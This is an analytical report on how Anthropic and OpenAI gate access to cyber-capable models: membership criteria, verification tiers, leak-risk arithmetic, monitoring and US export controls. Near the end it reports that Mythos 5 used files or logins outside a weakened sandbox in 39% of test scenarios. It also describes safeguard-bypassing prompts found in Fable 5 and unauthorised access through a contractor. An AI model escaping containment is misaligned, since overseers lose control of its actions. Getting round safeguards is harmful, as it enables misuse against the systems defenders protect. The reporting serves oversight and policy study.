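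The codebase criterion fits the government members badly, because few outsiders run software written by ENISA or KISA. These agencies matter because they help others defend themselves. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Financial Times earlier in the year that he was keen to share Mythos with governments allied to the United States. Being a US ally seems to have counted towards admission, although Anthropic did not list it among the criteria.

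Anthropic never published a full list of members, a method for scoring candidates or a way to appeal against a refusal. It did not set out the security requirements in either announcement. An organisation that was not admitted could not tell whether its software was too obscure, its security was too weak or Anthropic had not reached it yet.

### Who was left out

Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join, however many people used their software. Anthropic had made that rule before it had the model. Russian firms already could not buy its services, and in September 2025 it closed a gap that had let Chinese companies buy them through foreign subsidiaries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes the new terms, which exclude any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic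 argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that such companies could use its models to train their own.

Mosk names Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky among the excluded firms. Their exclusion is hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting as many people as possible. Lenovo sells computers around the world, so an unfixed flaw in its software also endangers people in the countries that Anthropic wants to defend. Members could scan open-source code from anywhere, but not a Chinese company's private code.

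Independent researchers were not admitted either. Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. None of them had access to Mythos Preview, although they were now competing with in-house teams that did.

Anthropic told maintainers of open-source software that they could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Most small maintainers, however, got help indirectly, when a member or Anthropic scanned their code and sent them a report. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers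 would probably need the most advanced security tools, far more than the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing.

India had no members at first. Within ten days of the launch, three Indian financial technology companies had asked to test the model on their own systems: Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which owns the payments service Paytm (Bloomberg, *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). According to The Tech Portal, India's software industry association, Nasscom, also wrote to Anthropic, arguing that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world. That was a strong argument on Anthropic's own terms, since a flaw in such code would affect far more people than the direct customers of the company that maintains it.

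Reports conflict on what access India then received. The Indian Express reported on 7 June that four government bodies, including the national computer emergency team, CERT-In, were understood to have access, and that talks continued about the large IT services companies. Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* put the number of Indian members in single digits. But IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that on 3 July S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, said the country was still negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing. Ten days later IANS named US export restrictions as a key obstacle.

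The export controls of 12 June may explain the difference, if they stopped Anthropic from supplying agencies it had already approved. Another possibility is that Krishnan meant the newer Mythos 5. He estimated that India could do 60% to 70% of its planned security testing with models it already had and needed Mythos for the rest.

### What allied governments asked for

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before the launch, and some British financial institutions had access by the end of May. On 8 June, the telecoms firm BT became the first British company to confirm its membership.

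Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The model had found flaws in software that European banks and governments rely on, but no EU institution could see the findings. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic and sent officials to San Francisco in late May. Anthropic then offered a place to ENISA, but not to the central bank.

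The two sides still had to agree on terms. Dubois and Murgia reported that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems. Any member that uses a model on someone else's servers faces the same question, because scanning private code with the model means sending that code to whoever runs it.

ENISA began testing around September, about three months after the offer, partly because of the US export controls. By then it had Mythos 5 but not the latest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A source told the outlet that Britain's institute did not have 5.1 either. ENISA and the Commission have since been drafting a European blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

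South Korea's government had also been trying to join but had made little progress by late May. On 29 May its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that Japan was already in both Anthropic's group and OpenAI's equivalent for governments. Within a week a ministry official told The Korea Times (2026) that KISA had joined Project Glasswing and gained access to the model.

Admission did not give any of these governments a right to stay. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. They note that users in allied countries lost Anthropic's newest models in June with no warning and no remedy under their contracts, and they recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access in advance. A guarantee would be more useful to a country than admission alone, but the US government would have to agree to it as well as the developer, because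 the US Commerce Department issued the order that cut off access in June.

### How large a group should be

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan published a theory of clubs, which he treated as groups that share something they can keep from outsiders. The usual example is a swimming pool. Each new member helps pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded, so the club should grow until the crowding caused by one more member would outweigh that member's contribution.

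For an access programme the crowding is mostly risk. The developer should admit another organisation as long as the security it adds is worth more than the extra risk of a leak and the cost of supporting it. Suppose the group has n members, and each has the same chance p of leaking access to the model in a given year, whatever happens at the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

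A new member changes the outcome only if nobody else leaks, which has probability (1 − p)^n, and it then leaks with probability p. If H is the harm that a leak would do and c is the cost of support, the developer should admit an organisation that adds security worth b when

b > H × p × (1 − p)^n + c

With an invented p of 0.1% a year, the risk grows as follows.

| Members | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Extra chance from one more member (percentage points) |
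|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.095 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.037 |

The total risk of a leak rises quickly, but each new member adds less to it than the one before, because the model is more likely to have leaked already. If a leak would do 1,000 units of harm, the 51st member is worth admitting only if it adds about 0.95 units of security plus enough to cover its support costs. For the 1,001st member, the 0.95 falls to about 0.37. If every member added the same amount of security, the best group would therefore be either very small or very large. In practice, a developer tends to admit the makers of the most widely used software first, so later members add less security too, and a medium-sized group can be best.

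H also falls over time. Once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, a leak does little further damage, and the developer should admit almost anyone it can afford to support. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 members to 200 in two months, and in October Anthropic merged it into a programme that takes applications. The formula predicts growth, but better safeguards would have produced the same growth.

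In Buchanan's clubs, the members themselves benefit from what they share, such as a swimming pool. Most of the benefit of an operating system patched through Project Glasswing goes to people outside the programme, so members choosing the group's size for their own sake would admit too few others. Anthropic decides the size instead, and it has its own reasons to admit fewer or more.

In April the White House was already worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model, which is crowding in Buchanan's sense. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Five weeks later Anthropic took on more than twice as many new members as it had proposed in April. It was also paying for much of the members' use with $100 million in credits,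 which came to about $2 million each for 50 organisations and would come to $500,000 each for 200.

### Why real leaks do not follow the formula

The formula gives every member the same chance of a leak, but some organisations are much more careful than others. Suppose the first 50 members each have a 0.1% chance of a leak in a year, and the next 150, with smaller security teams, each have a 0.5% chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 55%, compared with 18% if all 200 were as careful as the first 50. Security requirements for admission are meant to keep later members close to the standard of the early ones, so they may matter more than the number of members.

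The number of organisations is also a crude measure of how many people could leak. After outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, said "It was bound to happen" and estimated that thousands of people probably had access across the first 40 or so companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

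The April incident also shows how one leak can lead to another. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat group began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted from details of Anthropic's past practices, which had been exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The access did not depend on a mistake by any member of Project Glasswing, and a smaller membership would not have prevented it.

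Shared weak points like this one create a minimum risk that remains however few members there are. If the example with equal members also includes a 2% yearly chance of a leak through Anthropic or its suppliers, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 6.8% for 50 members, but only from 63% to 64% for 1,000. So the smaller the group, the more the developer's own security matters. Members also reach the model through the same few services, run by Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a fault in one could expose many members at once.

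Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that organisations cleared to use restricted AI tools "become high-value targets". A published list of members would help attackers choose among them, which is a reasonable argument for keeping names private. Beals drew the opposite conclusion and called for checks that outsiders could verify.

A leaked login does less harm than a stolen copy of the model, because Anthropic can close an account once it learns of the abuse. The chat group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch, though it had not used the model for attacks. But if a thief steals a member's list of unfixed flaws, Anthropic cannot take it back.

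### For and against choosing by hand

The best argument for Anthropic's method is speed. The launch partners were at work before the announcement, whereas ENISA, which negotiated its terms, ran its first test about three months after the offer. A hand-picked list can also concentrate on organisations where each flaw found protects many people. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from only 33 organisations, an average of about 3,900 each.

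That average shows that large organisations had many flaws to find, but it can't show that Anthropic chose its members well, because nobody knows how many flaws the excluded organisations would have found with the same model. The 33 organisations that answered may also have been the most active.

The main objection to choosing members in private is that a company can favour its business partners, and several known members of Project Glasswing have business ties to Anthropic. Of the eleven outside launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell the model through their clouds. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that Anthropic also had new computing deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Anthropic's May funding round included $15 billion that the largest cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Samsung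 and SK hynix joined the same round as what Anthropic called strategic infrastructure partners, and both reportedly entered Project Glasswing within weeks. Kim, in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*, called their entry a natural extension of that relationship. Three of the five companies whose names came out in June were investors.

Other facts suggest that financial ties to Anthropic did not decide membership. SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and held a stake worth close to 2 trillion won, yet it was not in the first group and at one point gave up trying to join. It revived its bid only after South Korean government bodies entered OpenAI's programme. Anthropic also admitted Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. The government agencies had no money invested in the company.

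Some overlap between members and companies with ties to Anthropic would be likely even without favouritism, because the companies whose code runs on hundreds of millions of machines are mostly the ones rich enough to invest in an AI developer or sell it chips and computing power. Organisations with equally important software and no ties to Anthropic would help show whether favouritism played a part. India's IT services companies are the closest example. Nasscom had argued for including them because of their reach, but they were still in talks when Samsung had reportedly been admitted. However, the US government also had a say over foreign members, and Anthropic has not disclosed whom it refused, so bias towards investors remains plausible but unproven.

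It is even harder to test whether Anthropic favoured existing customers, because the company publishes no customer list. Access has become more open since October, when organisations became able to apply under published tiers. In November Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, announced that it had obtained Mythos 5.2 that way. It, too, lists itself as a registered member of Anthropic's partner network.

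## What members may do and what they must accept

Data Ingenious had to apply for Mythos 5.2, and applying is now the usual way to join both large access programmes. The applicant describes its security work and proves its identity. The developer assigns an access tier, and an administrator at the member organisation switches on the looser safeguards for chosen accounts. The developer then monitors use and can narrow or withdraw access.

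Developers block dangerous requests by training the model to decline them and by running classifiers that can stop a request before the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two methods on an internal set of requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with the classifiers on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Applicants who want to do advanced work therefore gain almost nothing if only the classifiers are lifted. The test leaves out routine defensive requests, where lifting the classifiers probably helps more.

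### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from either a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited all of them from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

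On 14 April OpenAI added tiers above the basic one. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less security work and could analyse compiled software without its source code. According to Willison (2026), individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government document, processed by the company Persona. Enterprises went through an OpenAI representative. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic had chosen its own list by hand and announced it a week earlier.

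GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels: the public model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and the Cyber version for specialised work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding or staying inside a hacked machine.

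The name Daybreak also dates from May, when CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as combining OpenAI's models with its coding tool, Codex. Trusted Access for Cyber became the part of Daybreak that determines who gets which model. On 10 August OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for the Red tier. Days earlier the company had delayed Astra, a forthcoming model, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

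An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pass the identity check and, since 1 September, protect the account with a physical security key. An enterprise applies through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills, its planned work and the workspace it will use. Buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval. After approval, the standard safeguards stay in place until an administrator enables the looser ones for particular users or projects. Members may work under the looser safeguards only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

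Blue has become less useful as OpenAI's models have improved. At the end of November, it lifted safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, Blue users got lighter safeguards only inside an organisation that also held Red approval. The GPT-6.2 models required Red itself, which individuals cannot apply for, although a few hold it as exceptions. An individual defender who has passed every check therefore mostly gets OpenAI's newest models with the same safeguards as an unverified customer, except possibly in the separate Daybreak plugin for Codex. OpenAI had said in April that more permissive models would need tighter controls, but the result is hard to reconcile with its promise of broad access.

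In August, OpenAI told applicants that they could not retry or appeal a verification check and that its support staff could not override the result.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began by limiting Project Glasswing's members to using Mythos Preview for defensive security work, which it expected to include searching code for flaws, examining compiled programs and penetration testing. Attackers use many of the same techniques, so the limit depended on whose systems members tested and why.

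A separate Cyber Verification Program covered the models that Anthropic sold to everyone. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* described it in July as a free scheme for professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards interrupted. The program had one level, and approval could come the same day. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, described a block in the morning and an approval that afternoon. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September, told one applicant that Anthropic would no longer block basic penetration testing and bug bounty work by default. The approval covered a single account, so a team with several accounts had to apply for each one.

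On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as those for power grids, flight and interbank transfers. Every tier includes Mythos models, so the tiers differ mainly in which techniques Anthropic unblocks. Limits on techniques are easier to enforce automatically than limits on purpose, because a technique is easier to recognise in a request.

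Project Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models that were current at the time. By December, Anthropic was telling other applicants that most critical infrastructure organisations doing defensive work did not need that tier. Some members may therefore have broader permissions than Anthropic would grant them if they applied today.

Red Team applicants must supply evidence of their work. A penetration-testing firm can show an accreditation, a recent CVE credit in its own name, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams) or authority to assign CVE numbers. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. These criteria are much more concrete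 than those for Project Glasswing, although Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that meeting them does not guarantee approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand was delaying Red Team reviews in early December.

Specialized Access has no target time because Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organisation might not get access, including doubts about its identity and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to share them. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applicants can reapply after seven days.

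No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic's classifiers make mistakes, so they may still block work that members are permitted to do.

### Monitoring and the 30-day record

Both companies watch for misuse. To do this, Anthropic by default requires members using a Mythos model to let it keep their traffic data for 30 days, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An automated system flags suspicious use, which people can then review. A month of requests can show a member working its way into somebody else's network even if each request looks harmless on its own.

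Stored traffic also poses a risk to honest members, because it can contain their private code and unfixed flaws found in that code. Many companies insist on zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or responses after answering.

Anthropic lets customers who already had such an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep it inside the programme. For others it has built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. Help Net Security reported in November that the feature was in private beta with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. Until it is widely available, Anthropic is least able to review past traffic from customers with an exemption, many of which are presumably large companies with strict privacy rules.

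Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and in April the company warned that its more permissive models might not be available with it. To use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised model, in a project with zero data retention, an organisation must also set up Private Safety Processing.

### Biology, and code scanning without an application

The cyber tiers leave Anthropic's biology safeguards in place. A hospital group that researches drugs and tests its own networks would need two approvals, one for a cyber tier and one under the Life Sciences Verification Program.

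In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported an update that cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, mostly for health and teaching questions. *Expanding support for scientists*, which Anthropic published later that month, explained that professional biology and drug development were still blocked on Fable and that most researchers had to use the less capable Opus models.

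Anthropic partnered with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants by late August. Researchers could apply in November. The government has therefore been involved in access for life scientists as well as for the top cyber tier.

Enterprise customers can still use Mythos models outside both programmes through Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner. Anthropic first added Mythos 5 to it on 21 August, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The product also monitors the code for changes and tracks whether the customer has fixed each flaw. Anthropic can presumably offer it more widely because a scanner limits what a customer can ask the model to do.

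The public models have improved as well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that version could find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Verification therefore matters most to people who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable or to attack a system with permission.

### The tiers in December 2026

The table gives the rules that OpenAI published at the end of November and those that Anthropic published on 2 December. Anthropic also offers its three cyber tiers through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where customers must link their cloud account to an Anthropic account before applying.

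| Route | Who can apply | What they must show | What it opens | Main duties and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, enterprises, governments | Individuals: identity. Organisations: details of their security work | Malware analysis, incident response and patch checks, with fewer refusals up to GPT-6 Sol | Internal use only; individuals need a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Grounds for a separate approval | Advanced authorised testing, with fewer refusals on the newest models and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Internal use only; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
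| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID; organisations add registration details | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Data retention; multi-factor login, phishing-resistant from 15 December |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing work | Penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users; data retention; phishing-resistant login, background checks, company-controlled devices |
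| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, and which tasks Red Team Access blocks | High-risk testing of critical systems | Up to 25 users; Red Team duties plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Enough to pass Anthropic's vetting | Mythos models for biology research | 30-day retention by default |
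| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | No cyber verification | Code scans with Mythos 5.2 | Use only within the product |

Neither company's programme page gives an end date for approvals, but members may have to be checked again for a new model. OpenAI did not carry existing Trusted Access approvals over to Daybreak Red, and it plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

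### One request from three applicants

OpenAI's May announcement included a test of how the access levels differ. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used piece of web software, to check that a fix worked. The public GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model built a small vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it. The user then asked to try the exploit on a live website. The model with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

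Suppose a hospital's online patient portal may contain such a flaw. A security analyst at the hospital, a penetration-testing firm and a lone researcher each ask for the same analysis, reproducing the flaw on a private copy of the software and then testing the live portal.

The hospital applies as an organisation. Defense Access covers checking a flaw, so the analyst can probably do the first step. Testing the live portal is penetration testing, so the hospital would need Red Access, a named team of testers, and evidence of its security programme and the team's skills. Most hospitals would hire a firm instead, and Anthropic says the firm should then apply. At OpenAI, the analyst could use Blue with GPT-6 Sol to test the private copy, but would need Red to test the live portal.

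The firm can qualify for Red Team Access, which unblocks both steps, but the portal belongs to a client, the hospital. Anthropic counts work on a client's system as external use and requires a separate approval for the service, which a company officer must sign off. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the hospital may receive only the finished report.

OpenAI's rules for the firm are less clear. Members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but they may not use Daybreak in work for customers. OpenAI directs firms that do such work to its partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that a partner agrees the limits of the work with its customer and does not share its access to the model.

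The lone researcher can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue by showing a government ID and possibly taking a live selfie. Either should be enough to check a flaw on a private copy, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, and its classifiers may separate the two differently than the researcher expects. Neither programme lets the researcher test the live portal, even if the hospital runs a bug bounty and invites such tests, because an individual cannot normally get the tier that allows penetration testing.

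| Applicant | Likely tier (Anthropic / OpenAI) | Private copy | Live portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital analyst | Defense / Blue | Yes, probably | No |
| Penetration-testing firm | Red Team / Red | Yes | Yes, with the hospital's permission and the approvals for client work |
| Lone researcher | Defense / Blue | Yes, probably | No |

The researcher may be the most skilled of the three. Both companies rely on credentials because an accreditation or a registration is far easier to check than skill or honesty.

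### Where the rules can fail

Identity checks do little good if someone else later uses the account. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* calls a compromised account the most obvious way into such a programme and argues that physical keys make these accounts harder to obtain and resell. People can type a password or texted code into a fake website, but a physical key will not complete the login there. The FIDO Alliance has an interest in this argument because it promotes this kind of login, but the reasoning is sound.

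API keys are a weaker point. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and anyone who steals it can do the same until it expires or someone cancels it. Anthropic currently makes Defense Access members replace their keys at least every seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, which is enough for a good deal of searching. Anthropic will stop accepting these keys in Defense Access from 15 December and recommends short-lived credentials issued to a particular program instead. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key alone is not enough.

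Anthropic relies on members' own statements for several of its requirements. Applicants attest that they run background checks and control their devices, and an organisation could exaggerate. Anthropic enforces other limits technically. If a Red Team member exceeds its limit of 75 users, Anthropic cuts off every workspace until the number falls.

Contractors make access harder to control. One of the people who accessed Mythos Preview without permission in April worked for an Anthropic contractor. At the two upper tiers, members may now add only people from the team they named in their application. On Anthropic's Team plan, however, Defense Access applies to every user, so a small company cannot give its security staff the looser safeguards without also giving them to any contractor with an account.

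A member that resold access could undo the vetting by letting in users the developer had never checked. OpenAI forbids members to resell, embed or pass on Daybreak access. Anthropic can remove members that serve customers without its approval. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not for products that let customers prompt it.

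It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a member is working on its own products or its customers' systems. The Tech Portal reported that Data Ingenious's chief executive described Mythos 5.2 security as "now delivered to our customers". If the company scans its own email software and ships a safer version, Anthropic counts that as internal use. Scanning customers' systems would need a separate approval. The company's stated plans concern its own products, and it has not disclosed its tier, so the remark is not evidence of a breach.

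Cloud platforms put another company between the developer and the user. In April OpenAI warned that it might know less about who was using a model on third-party platforms, and why, yet by late November it offered both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic excludes Bedrock customers from its programme unless they have a retention exemption, because the service does not yet support human review of flagged requests.

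A verified member could also misuse its own access. Neither the model nor its classifiers can confirm that a user has permission to attack a website, so the developer relies on the member's promise and on catching abuse afterwards. OpenAI tells enterprise applicants on its *Request Daybreak Access* form that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

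Even if a member follows every rule, the model may go beyond the task it was given. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these rates don't predict how often models do this in ordinary work. Members that received Mythos 5 in June were using the version with the higher rate. In August, OpenAI named both misuse and misalignment as risks of reduced safeguards. It urged Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run, and to keep security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

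OpenAI's verification process failed in the summer of 2026. The company corrected a technical fault, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised for what it called "our error". It asked some users to verify again under the current requirements but did not promise to restore their access. OpenAI did not publish how many accounts were affected or say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check, so outsiders can't tell whether it mainly inconvenienced honest defenders or left a gap in the safeguards.

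## How the US government came to influence the list

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules for their access tiers, but from June 2026 they no longer decided alone who received their strongest models first. The White House began by asking developers to cooperate. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and by the end of the month officials were approving OpenAI's customers.

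### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to devise the classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to submit models for review.

While a model is still in development, its developer can ask whether it is covered. Before deciding, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director (the White House's head of cyber policy), the president's science adviser and CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray described having an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial products as a significant choice (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

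Under the order, a developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe this period as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that used the full 30 days and then gave its partners two months would release the model to the public about three months after it was ready.

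CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing models before release since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with reduced safeguards. The order added a role for the government in choosing a developer's early customers.

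Early access for trusted partners is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for applying. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Project Glasswing's launch partners were all larger organizations.

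The order also created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which the Treasury had 30 days to set up with voluntary participation from AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from unknowingly scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. This addresses the bottleneck in checking and patching that Anthropic had described. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Storing sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could also make those systems a target.

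Section 3(c), the clause that denies any licensing requirement, limits only the order's section on frontier models. Another provision preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. A third gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the no-licensing promise. The Commerce Department already had powers over exports, and it used them ten days later.

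### Amazon's warning and the shutdown of 12 June

Amazon, a Project Glasswing launch partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised the alarm. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the events for Fortune in *The week that changed AI*, using accounts from more than half a dozen people on different sides. Amazon researchers who tested Fable 5 after its release on 9 June found prompts that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic.

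On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

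Amazon has not confirmed the conversation. It said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to act as it did. GeekWire reported that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, so a shutdown was against Amazon's financial interest.

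The government may have been ready to act before Jassy called. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that Anthropic wanted to admit to Project Glasswing, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The total is close to the roughly 150 new members Anthropic announced on 2 June. If these are the same organisations, Anthropic added about a third of them without prior approval.

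One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. Other news accounts suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. If the source is right, the government had already got a member removed from an access programme just by asking.

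On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. From then on Anthropic needed a licence before it could make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

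The letter restricted access only for foreigners. But US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction also covered foreign customers in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

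The reasons for the order remain in dispute, partly because the department did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) instead attributed the order to a group linked to China gaining access to Mythos.

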